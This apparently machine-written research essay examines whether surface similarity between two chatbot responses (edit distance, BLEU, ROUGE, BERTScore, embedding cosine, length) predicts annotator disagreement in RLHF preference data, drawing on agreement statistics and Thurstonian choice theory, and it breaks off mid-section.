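# Response similarity as a predictor of annotator disagreement

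## Preference pairs and the reasons annotators disagree

A preference pair is a prompt with two candidate responses, usually both from language models. An annotator reads them and picks the better response or, if the interface allows it, declares a tie. Companies and researchers collect thousands of these choices to train language models and rank them against each other. Annotators often choose differently on the same pair, and some pairs take them far longer than others. A program can measure how similar two responses are before anyone reads them, so it would be useful if similarity predicted which pairs annotators will disagree on or take longer to judge. Such measures are generally called surface similarity. They may count the character edits that turn one response into the other, compare the responses' lengths, or compare their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes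 to represent a text's meaning.

Preference pairs are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks RLHF into four steps. First, annotators rank a model's outputs. Second, designers combine the rankings where several people judged the same outputs. Third, they use the rankings to train a reward model, which scores any response. Fourth, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. By the third step, disagreements among annotators have usually been reduced to a single score per response.

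### How annotators label a pair

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn, after which the conversation continued from the chosen reply. The two replies could come from the same model or from different ones. Workers also marked how strong their preference was, and the team kept only comparisons above the weakest level, so the dataset has no ties. The researchers did not filter workers by agreement. They hoped a varied dataset would be as useful for the effort as a smaller, more carefully validated one, and later found that they agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

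The source of the two responses affects how alike they tend to be. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) always paired responses from two different models, drawn from a pool of 17. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), one model answered each question twice, with and without access to facts about the participant. An automatic screen then kept 15 out of 100 pairs, favoring those that differed most in substance. A dataset built that way contains few near-duplicates, so it offers little evidence about them.

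Most pairs get a single label because of cost. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotating one pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70. At 50 cents a label, $10,000 buys 20,000 pairs with one label each or 5,000 pairs with four. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the majority vote of three labelers agreed with the researchers' own choices 77% of the time, against 72% for one labeler, but the researchers still usually collected one label per pair so they could get through more comparisons. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes one-time comparisons as typical of large-scale RLHF. They are also typical of Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors write their own prompts and vote between two models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that among the site's most heavily sampled model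 pairs, over 99.9% of prompts occurred only once for a given pair.

Measuring disagreement requires several labels on the same pair. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) sent 5% of its queries to five labelers each, enough to estimate an overall agreement rate. Some later datasets have several labels on every pair. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) and its successor HelpSteer3-Preference asked for three to five annotators per pair. MultiPref has four labels on each of its 10,461 comparisons, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from experts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, searched for more corpora that keep each annotator's label and found few. PRISM, for instance, has one participant per conversation, so no two people judge the same pair. Much of what researchers know about disagreement therefore comes from a few datasets.

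Designers also have to decide whether to allow ties. HelpSteer2-Preference offered "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in each direction but no option for equally good responses, because Wang and colleagues wanted annotators to look harder at small differences instead of avoiding a choice. A person who sees no difference must then still pick a response, and that choice looks like any other in the data. A tie option lets annotators record that they see no clear difference. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* answered "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgments. On Chatbot Arena, Lee found a median tie rate of 11.4% across model pairs, and 21.1% among pairs with nearly even win rates. But ties also depend partly on the annotator, because people differ in how readily they declare them. Among the annotators of aesthetic quality in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026),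 the tie rate ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus.

Strength labels have a similar weakness. Ten participants in the memory study judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same side in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) they had first labelled "much better" and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) they had labelled "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few repeats it could be due to chance. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one vendor tended towards "better", while those from another clustered near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors' training habits partly explain this.

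Still, the labels carry some information. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, weighting each pair by its stated strength raised a reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test for such models, from 91.5 to 92.7. On MultiPref, Kaufmann and colleagues gained only 0.6 points from using stated strength, which they could not distinguish from chance. They gained 3.0 points when they used agreement among the four annotators instead. At least in that dataset, agreement among annotators was a better guide to the size of a preference than any one annotator's strength rating.

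### Measuring disagreement

Disagreement on a pair is the chance that two annotators, drawn at random, choose differently. Let p be the share of annotators who choose the first response. Two annotators differ if one picks the first response and the other the second, which can happen in two orders, so

disagreement = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 this gives 0.50, the highest value possible with two options. The value falls slowly at first. With a 70 to 30 majority, two random annotators will still differ 42% of the time, and at p = 0.9 they will differ 18% of the time. If annotators can also choose a tie, the probability of disagreement is one minus the sum of the squared shares, and its maximum rises to two thirds. This is relevant to Jha's finding that the two experts on a MultiPref item disagree 50.1% of the time, because MultiPref allows ties and so gave its experts more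 than two options.

Testing whether similarity predicts disagreement requires knowing which pairs annotators split on, and an overall agreement rate doesn't show this. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The rate would be about the same if annotators split roughly 83 to 17 on every pair, or if they split evenly on 55% of pairs and were unanimous on the rest.

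Raw agreement also depends on how much agreement luck would produce. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of zero means agreement is no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement. Suppose two annotators agree on 72% of pairs. If each uses both options equally often, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is 0.44. If both pick the second response 80% of the time out of habit, chance agreement rises to 68%, and kappa falls to about 0.13. Weighted kappa treats "much better" against "much worse" as a larger disagreement than "slightly better" against "slightly worse". Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can be used with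 any number of annotators and with missing labels.

Published kappa values depend on how the labels were collected and filtered. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where annotators rated the two responses separately. For HelpSteer2-Preference, weighted kappa was 0.489 on the raw labels. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar labels on each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping another 22% of pairs, where the labels averaged about zero, raised it to 0.878. This filtering is sensible for training a reward model, but it removes the evidence needed to study disagreement.

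Agreement scores also depend on how ties are treated. The scoring rule in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives half a point when only one of two annotators declares a tie, so its agreement score of 0.72 is not comparable to 72% agreement reported elsewhere. Coyne's more basic objection is that kappa and alpha measure quality only where annotators should converge on a shared standard. The participants in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) were told to follow their own opinion, with no external rubric, so low agreement among them would not be a defect.

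Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the share p to a difference in quality. It gives each response a score r and sets

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of about 0.85 gives 0.7, and a gap of about 2.2 gives 0.9. Disagreement in this model depends only on the quality gap, the difference in value between the two responses. Two near-copies and two wholly different essays therefore get the same prediction if the gap is the same. Under this model, an even split can only mean that the responses are equally good.

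### Four ways to split a vote

That interpretation is too narrow, as shown by four simple pairs of responses to the question "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?"

| Pair | First response | Second response | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. | One space |
| 2 | Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. | Water boils at 110 °C at sea level. | One digit |
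| 3 | Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. | At sea level, the boiling point of water is 100 °C. | Phrasing |
| 4 | Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. | A correct explanation of 300 words | Length and detail |

Most readers do not notice the difference between the two responses in Pair 1. If the interface forces them to choose, they will guess or click whichever response is nearer the mouse.

Pair 3 is a near-tie because annotators can see that the sentences differ but value them about equally. Lee uses the term more broadly, for any comparison whose observed vote is close to even. That definition would include all four conditions whenever they split the vote.

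In a hard comparison, one response really is better, but detecting this takes effort, time or expertise. Pair 2 is hard only for people who skim or don't know the boiling point of water. Longer texts provide better examples. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking the links.

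Disagreement on Pair 4 is likely to come from divided taste, where annotators have stable but opposite preferences. One person wants the number, another wants to know why altitude matters, and each would make the same choice again next week. Zhang and colleagues trace most disagreements in two datasets to causes like these, including style and unclear prompts, rather than to error.

Whether the condition holds depends on both the pair and its readers. A copy editor, for example, may notice the missing space in Pair 1 immediately and be bothered by it.

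Votes alone are not enough to tell which condition is at work. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves this for a simple model of annotators. Each annotator has a stable lean on a pair, from −1 (always the second response) to +1 (always the first), and on some occasions has no strict preference, in which case a forced choice is random with equal odds. Three numbers then describe the pair: the average lean, the variance of the lean across annotators, and the share of occasions without a preference. Forced votes, one per anonymous annotator, determine the average lean but leave the other two numbers free within wide limits. An exact 50–50 split could come from annotators who all waver at random, from two camps that never waver, or from annotators with no preference at all. Collecting more votes of the same kind only measures the 50% more precisely. Asking the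 same annotator twice and offering a tie option can separate the three cases, although a tie option by itself does not separate an indistinguishable pair from a near-tie.

The cause of a disagreement matters because the remedies conflict. Saravanan and colleagues list three: averaging the noise away, building models that adapt to the individual, and asking again while allowing people to abstain. Averaging works for a hard comparison if most annotators get it right, but when annotators' tastes are divided, it erases one group's preferences.

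*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* noted early on that comparisons lack a clear right answer, "especially for pairs of similar outputs". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, when the weakest labelers compared two summaries from one model, to about 85%, when the best labelers compared a model's summary with the reference summary. But two samples from one model tend to be alike in quality as well as wording, and *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports lower agreement when the systems being compared are close in quality. Similarity might predict disagreement only because similar responses are often about equally good.

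Pairs 1 and 2 show how that shortcut can fail. The responses in each pair differ by a single character, so a count of edits rates both pairs as equally similar, but annotators should be divided on Pair 1 and nearly unanimous on Pair 2. Response time, the time from seeing a pair to choosing, includes reading, so Pair 4 will take longer than Pair 3 even for someone who never hesitates. The question is whether surface similarity predicts disagreement and slow choices, and if it does, through which of the four conditions.

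## How the similarity of two responses is measured

The surface similarity measures described here need only the two responses. Separability requires many sampled responses from two models, and some other measures require the models' token probabilities.

### Edit distance

Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A program finds it by starting from the beginnings of the texts. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of text a and the first j characters of text b. Turning i characters into nothing takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i, and likewise D(0, j) = j. Every other value depends on three neighbors:

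D(i, j) = min { D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + c }

Here c is 0 if the two characters at positions i and j are the same and 1 if they differ. The three terms stand for a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution. This is the full table for turning "100" into "110", the only difference in Pair 2:

| | (start) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(start)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
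| **1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **0** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **0** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The answer is in the bottom right corner: one edit.

Ten edits change a sentence much more than an essay, so researchers usually divide the number of edits by the length of the longer text, which gives a value between 0 and 1. In *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) computed this value over tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. It averages 0.10 in their dataset of sentences with one changed or negated word, and 0.54 in a standard benchmark of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings.

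Pairs 1 and 2 each need one edit in 35 characters, a distance of 0.03. When whole words are counted instead, deleting the space in Pair 1 takes two edits because it merges "100" and "°C" into one word, while the wrong temperature in Pair 2 takes only one. The pair with the factual error then counts as more similar. Pair 3 has a word distance of 11, the highest possible for sentences of 8 and 11 words, even though the two sentences have the same meaning. Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving a phrase, so reordering a sentence can take as many edits as rewriting it.

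### Word overlap

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, it takes the share pₙ of one text's n-grams that also occur in the other. It then combines the four shares and multiplies by a penalty, BP, that is below 1 when the first text is the shorter one:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

In Pair 2, only one number differs, so the responses share seven of eight words, five of seven two-word runs, three of six three-word runs and one of five four-word runs. BLEU is therefore (7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) = 0.50. The same one-word change in the middle of a 300-word response would leave BLEU at about 0.99.

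BLEU can also change when the two texts are swapped. It was designed to compare a translation with a reference, and a preference pair has no reference. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) averaged the scores from both directions in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*.

ROUGE, a family of measures from research on summarization, works similarly. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. One common version divides twice the length of that series by the total number of words in the two texts. In Pair 3 the longest series has three words, for example "at sea level", so ROUGE-L is 6/19, or 0.32.

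The table applies these measures to the four example pairs. It ignores capitals and punctuation when counting words, and splits words at spaces.

| Pair | What differs | Character edits | Word edits | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One space | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | One digit | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | Phrasing | at least 16 | 11 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 4 | Length and detail | over 1,000 | at least 292 | at most 0.02 | at most 0.05 |

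BLEU is zero for Pair 1 because the merged word leaves no run of four words in common. Implementations often add a small smoothing term to avoid this. A tokenizer that always separated numbers from units would make the two sentences identical. Scores on short texts depend heavily on choices like these.

Word overlap also misses paraphrase. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "people like foreign cars", which BLEU rates as closer to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars".

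### BERTScore

BERTScore replaces exact word matches with approximate ones. A language model first turns each token into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. The similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

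Each token in one text is then paired with its most similar token in the other. The average similarity of these pairs is the recall R in one direction and the precision P in the other, and the score is 2PR/(P + R). Even unrelated sentences score well above zero, so Zhang, Kishore and colleagues measured the average score b of randomly paired sentences and rescaled the results to (score − b)/(1 − b). If b were 0.85, a raw score of 0.95 would become 0.67.

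They also tested the measure on question pairs, some of which were paraphrases. They scored each measure by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random paraphrase pair a higher score than a random non-paraphrase pair. Guessing would give 0.5. On ordinary questions, BLEU reached 0.707, ROUGE-L 0.740 and BERTScore 0.761. On pairs made by swapping words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", BLEU fell to 0.527 and ROUGE-L to 0.536, while BERTScore fell only to 0.685.

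BERTScore should therefore rate Pair 3 much higher than word overlap does. It helps less with Pair 2, where every token except the number has an exact counterpart.

### Cosine similarity of embeddings

An embedding model turns a whole response into one vector, and the cosine between two vectors is the usual measure of similarity in meaning. Embedding distance is one minus the cosine. This measure is quick to compute and handles paraphrase, but its scale differs between models. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) found that one family of models produced cosines between 0.6 and 1 for sentence pairs that people had rated no higher than 0.2 out of 1 for similarity.

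The cosine similarities of preference pairs also fall in a narrow range, because both responses answer the same prompt. Qiu and colleagues sampled responses from 18 models to 279 open-ended prompts. The average cosine was about 0.10 for random pairs of responses, 0.82 for two models answering the same prompt and 0.90 for one model answering it twice. A cosine of 0.85 is therefore ordinary for two responses to the same prompt.

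### Why a wrong fact barely moves an embedding

Cao compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its own negation. Across nine embedding models, the paraphrase's similarity to the headline ranged from 0.82 to 0.95, and the negation's from 0.93 to 0.97. The negation scored higher in eight models and tied in the ninth. The models did better over a larger set of sentences, where the closest paraphrases scored higher than the negation about 77% of the time. Looser paraphrases, which people had rated between 0.6 and 0.8, did so only about half the time.

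A negation keeps nearly all the original words, whereas a paraphrase replaces them. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) measured overlap as the share of distinct words that two texts have in common. This overlap was about 0.72 for sentences with a reversed meaning and 0.06 for full rewordings. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had equally high overlap, the two best embedding models distinguished them with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90. The test was small, with ten base sentences for each of two tasks, but it suggests that embeddings carry some information about negation, though differences in wording usually outweigh it.

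Training data also affects which differences an embedding model picks up. Chiang and colleagues compared 60 embedding models and found that those trained only on questions and answers were insensitive to negation, which makes sense because "yes, it is" and "no, it isn't" both answer the same question. Models trained on paraphrases and contradictions were very sensitive to negation because their training pushed contradictory sentences apart. Some models' embeddings also changed more with a typo than with a synonym, although readers easily see past typos. A trivial difference like the missing space in Pair 1 could therefore move an embedding more than a change of wording that readers notice.

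Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the number, for example 20% and 5%. On average, the correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers didn't measure the cosine between the two answers, but this result would be expected if the answers' embeddings were almost the same. They suggest that training mostly rewards models for matching whole sentences and paragraphs, so details like numbers get little weight. By the same reasoning, Pair 2 should have a cosine close to 1, about as high as Pair 1.

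The longer a text is, the less a small change affects its embedding. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), the embedding of a long sentence about grant funding had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with that of a nearly identical version and 0.98 with that of a version that said funding may *not* be available.

A shared template also dilutes the differences between long responses, making them look alike. Chatbot answers to one prompt often have the same tone and structure, with an introduction, a list of considerations and a closing offer of help. Some embedding models accept only short inputs, so researchers split a longer text into sentences and average the sentence vectors. If 18 of 20 sentences are near-copies and the other two contradict each other, the averages will still be very close.

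*IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of tone by taking a pair of teachers' comments with very low similarity scores and rewriting both in a more formal style without changing the content. Cosine similarity rose by between 17% and 82%, depending on the embedding model, while similarity scores from two large language models changed by 5% or less. The test used only one pair, so the exact percentages mean little.

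Visible formatting seems to matter less than tone. Qiu and colleagues analyzed 500 response pairs and found almost no correlation between embedding similarity and whether the responses matched in their use of headers (−0.02) or stock opening phrases (−0.04). Embedding similarity did correlate with similarity in the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech (0.54).

### Length difference

Absolute length difference is the number of characters, words or tokens by which one response is longer than the other. A gap of 100 words is large between responses of 50 and 150 words but small between responses of 900 and 1,000. Relative length difference corrects for this, for example by dividing the gap by the longer response's length, which gives 0.67 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. For Pair 4, the gap of 292 words becomes a relative difference of 0.97.

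Length adds information that embeddings mostly lack. In the same 500 pairs, length had a correlation of only 0.08 with embedding similarity. However, two responses of equal length can have nothing else in common, and Pair 2 has a length difference of zero despite its error.

### Do the scores match perceived similarity?

Qiu and colleagues asked eight people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of chatbot responses on a scale from 1 to 5. Three people rated each pair. They first rated overall similarity, and a day later rated the same pairs separately for meaning (what the responses say) and form (how they are written and laid out). The researchers had edited some responses to add variety in form.

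Annotators agreed more about form (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.606) than about overall similarity (0.373) or meaning (0.329). Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low agreement on meaning. When annotators saw some pairs again with the order reversed, they gave the same meaning rating in 19 of 24 cases and were never off by more than one point. Memory may have helped, since the repeats came in the same session, but people seem to differ in what they count as the same meaning. If so, no automatic score can match everyone's judgment.

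In the first round, annotators gave pairs of identical responses the top score in all 16 judgments. In the second round, they gave the top score for both meaning and form in 15 of 16 judgments, and a 4 for each in the remaining one. This shows that the annotators were paying attention, but the study did not test whether they would have noticed a single changed digit.

The automatic measures matched these ratings only moderately:

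| Measure | Correlation with perceived meaning |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.417 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.525 |
| BLEU | 0.538 |
| Sentence matching | 0.606 |

Sentence matching follows the BERTScore method but compares sentences instead of tokens. It used the same embedding model as the whole-response score, so the sentence embeddings still held much of the information lost in the single vector. With only 90 pairs, the order of the measures could change in another sample. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.140 with perceived form, which could be due to chance. Whether both responses used lists (0.590) and how much they differed in length (0.412) predicted it better.

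Two responses can have a high cosine similarity even when one of them is wrong. In one pair, both responses explained what a linear graph is, and their embeddings had a similarity of 0.852, but one gave a false definition that contradicted its own example. Annotators rated the pair 3 for meaning, 1 for form and 2 overall. In the original dataset, 25 people had rated the quality of each response, and the one with the false definition scored higher, at 3.92 against 3.20 out of 5. It was much shorter, which may have helped its score.

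*IDEAlign* tested similarity measures against expert judgment. Teachers read three comments on the same math lesson or student essay and picked the one whose ideas differed most from the others. Ten math educators completed 640 of these tasks and seven English teachers completed 458. Nam and colleagues then compared the experts' choices with the predictions of 36 automatic methods, using Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. These are some of the results:

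| Method | Math reasoning | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| BLEU | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Embeddings (OpenAI's ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| Topic model (BERTopic) | 0.619 | 0.495 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.541 | 0.374 |

BLEU and embeddings did no better than a uniform guess on math reasoning, and only slightly better on essay feedback. The comments shared few words, so there was little overlap for BLEU to measure.

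The result for embeddings is partly due to the scoring. Nam and colleagues had to convert pairwise similarities into probabilities, so they calculated the chance that a comment is the odd one out by dividing the similarity between the other two comments by the sum of all three pairwise similarities. Suppose two comments have a cosine similarity of 0.90 with each other and 0.80 with the third. The third is clearly the odd one out, but the formula gives it a probability of only 0.36, against 0.32 for each of the others. A method whose scores are all close together will therefore look close to random guessing even when it ranks the comments correctly. GPT-4.1 avoided this problem because it picked the odd one out directly, five times per task.

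The judge's advantage probably isn't only an artifact, since it was prompted to compare the content of the feedback and disregard tone and length. An embedding model doesn't offer that control. But the judge was less reliable on difficult cases. On math reasoning, GPT-4.1 matched the experts' majority choice in 70.6% of the tasks that experts had rated easy and 44.1% of those they had rated difficult. Guessing would match it in about 33%. Newer models may do better.

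## Why similarity can make a choice harder or easier

Choice theory gives reasons to expect both more and less disagreement on similar responses. Psychologists and economists developed these theories for weights, lotteries and consumer goods, but they carry over to text fairly directly. The predictions conflict less than they seem to, because similarity is predicted to increase disagreement when the quality gap is free to vary between pairs, and to reduce it among pairs with the same gap.

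### The smoothness argument

The argument that similarity raises disagreement has two premises. One is that value changes smoothly with text, so a small change to a response makes it only slightly better or worse. Let s be the distance between two responses on some measure of surface similarity, and let L be the most that value can change per unit of distance. Then

|v(A) − v(B)| ≤ L × s

The other premise is that the vote moves towards 50–50 as the quality gap shrinks, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model. If both premises hold, very similar responses must split annotators almost evenly.

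Suppose L is 2. At a distance of 0.1, the gap is at most 0.2, so at most 55% of annotators choose the better response and disagreement is at least 0.495. At a distance of 1, the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 2, and disagreement anywhere from 0.21 to 0.50. The argument therefore supports a firm prediction only for similar pairs. Two completely different essays can be equally good, so even if both premises were true, the correlation between similarity and disagreement might be modest.

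*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides some support for the premise about small gaps. It tested reward models only on pairs labelled "much better" because participants repeated their "slightly better" choices too inconsistently.

Smoothness is the weaker premise, as Pair 2 shows. If 90% of annotators choose the correct temperature, changing one character in 35 produces a gap of about 2.2, so L has to be at least 77. With L that large, the inequality allows a gap as high as 38 between two responses at a distance of 0.5, so it no longer rules anything out. Switching to embedding distance doesn't help, because a wrong number barely changes an embedding.

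The premise is more plausible if it says only that similar answers are similar in quality on average. Most small differences between two chatbot answers are probably harmless, since a model that writes nearly the same answer twice will usually get the same facts right or wrong both times. But this depends on where the pairs come from, and it would be a poor assumption for code or arithmetic, where one character can decide whether an answer is correct.

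### Errors that cancel

The opposing argument dates to 1927. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people's impressions of an item vary from one occasion to the next. A judge might rate a handwriting sample slightly higher today than tomorrow. When comparing two items, A and B, the judge picks whichever seems better at that moment. Let σA and σB be the standard deviations of the judge's impressions of A and B, and let ρ be the correlation between the judge's errors about A and B in the same comparison.

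If the impressions follow a normal distribution, so does the difference between them. Its mean is the quality gap and its variance is σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB. The chance that this difference is above zero is

P(A chosen over B) = Φ(gap / √(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

The correlation ρ matters because an error that raises both impressions by the same amount cancels out when they are compared. Thurstone's example was a judge in a generous mood, who overrates both handwriting samples. He also described the opposite effect, contrast, in which one unusually fine sample makes the other look worse. Contrast makes ρ negative, so a fixed gap becomes harder to see. For complex items such as handwriting and children's drawings, Thurstone thought it safe to assume that ρ was zero.

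He did not connect ρ to similarity. As Si (2026) explains in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, the economist Paulo Natenzon did so in a 2019 model, where the correlation between errors depends on how similar the options are. This might apply to text too. Suppose two responses have 20 sentences each and share 18 of them. An annotator misjudges the value of every sentence by an independent random amount of the same typical size. The errors on the 18 shared sentences raise or lower the annotator's estimates of both responses equally, so ρ is 18/20, or 0.9.

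With σA = σB = 1, the formula gives the following results:

| Gap | ρ | Share choosing the better response | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

For a gap of 0.5, raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 halves disagreement. If the gap also shrinks to 0.05, annotators are almost evenly split.

The break-even point lies between these cases. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 reduces the noise in the comparison by a factor of about 3.2, so annotators still do better than before as long as the gap stays above 0.16. If the gap and the noise shrink in proportion, similarity has no effect on the choice. The smoothness argument and Thurstone's formula are compatible because whether similarity raises or lowers disagreement depends on whether the gap or the noise shrinks faster.

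The vote on a pair therefore doesn't measure the size of the gap in quality. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three writing specimens, A, B and C. The gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B, but the impressions of B and C are also one and a half times as variable, so the better specimen wins 71% of the time in both comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model would treat the two gaps as equal.

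### Rectangles, bicycles and lotteries

In 1969, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Edward Russo tested how similarity affects choice by asking prison inmates in Michigan to pick the rectangle with the larger area from each pair. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) shows the results for three of the rectangles. One was slightly larger than the other two, which had equal areas. The inmates' answers were correct 85% of the time when the larger rectangle appeared beside the one of similar shape, but only 67% of the time when it appeared beside the one of a different shape, although the difference in area was the same.

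These shares correspond to a disagreement of 0.26 for the similar shapes and 0.44 for the different ones. Under Thurstone's formula, they imply that the noise is about 2.4 times as large for the different shapes as for the similar ones. If impressions of all three rectangles were equally variable and errors on the different shapes were uncorrelated, ρ for the similar shapes would be about 0.82.

A model in which only the gap matters can't produce this result, because it implies strong stochastic transitivity: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The larger rectangle beat the similar one 85% of the time, and the two smaller rectangles were chosen equally often against each other, so the larger rectangle should have beaten the different-shaped one at least 85% of the time. Rieskamp,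 Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, note that this condition is logically equivalent to independence from irrelevant alternatives, a result they credit to Tversky and Russo. For pairs, independence means that if A does better than B against one option, A should not do worse than B against any other option.

Rectangle comparisons have a correct answer and many preference pairs don't, but the same pattern occurs in choices about value. He and Natenzon retell an example attributed to the statistician L. J. Savage, in which a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell. The child still can't choose between either bicycle and the pony, but immediately prefers the bicycle with the bell to the one without it. An annotator might likewise hesitate between a short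 answer and a long explanation, even after someone corrects a typo in the short one, but would easily choose the corrected short answer over the original.

A 2012 experiment that He and Natenzon discuss found this in choices between money lotteries. The experimenters adjusted a risky lottery and a safer one until each of 21 Caltech students was about equally likely to choose either. They then added a third lottery that was clearly better than the safer one. Students chose it over the safer lottery 95% of the time, but over the risky one only 78% of the time.

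He and Natenzon study models in which the chance of choosing A depends on the gap divided by a distance between the options:

P(A chosen over B) = F(gap / d(A, B))

F is an increasing function with F(0) = 0.5, and d must behave like an ordinary distance, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Thurstone's formula is a special case in which the distance is the standard deviation of the perceived difference. They proved that choices fit some model of this kind if and only if they satisfy moderate transitivity, which is weaker than strong transitivity. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, moderate transitivity requires A to beat C more than 60% of the time, while strong transitivity requires at least 80%.

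Researchers could test this on language-model responses without choosing a similarity measure in advance. They would need three responses to the same prompt and many votes on each pair. If strong transitivity failed but moderate transitivity held, the quality gap alone would not explain the votes. Researchers could then check whether the pairs that looked hard to compare were also less similar.

### Trade-offs

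The distance in He and Natenzon's model can be almost anything, so it doesn't say which pairs will be hard. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose a specific measure for options with several attributes. They assume that an option's value is the weighted sum of its attributes. For each attribute, they take the difference between the options in units of value. The ease of a comparison then depends on

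ratio = |sum of the differences| / sum of the |differences|

The numerator is the quality gap, in which advantages and disadvantages offset each other. The denominator adds up their sizes, regardless of which option they favor. The ratio is 1 when every difference favors the same option and falls towards 0 as the differences cancel out.

Take two pairs of responses in which the first response is better by 2 points overall:

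| | Accuracy | Clarity | Detail | Gap | Sum of absolute differences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One difference | +2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Trade-off | +4 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |

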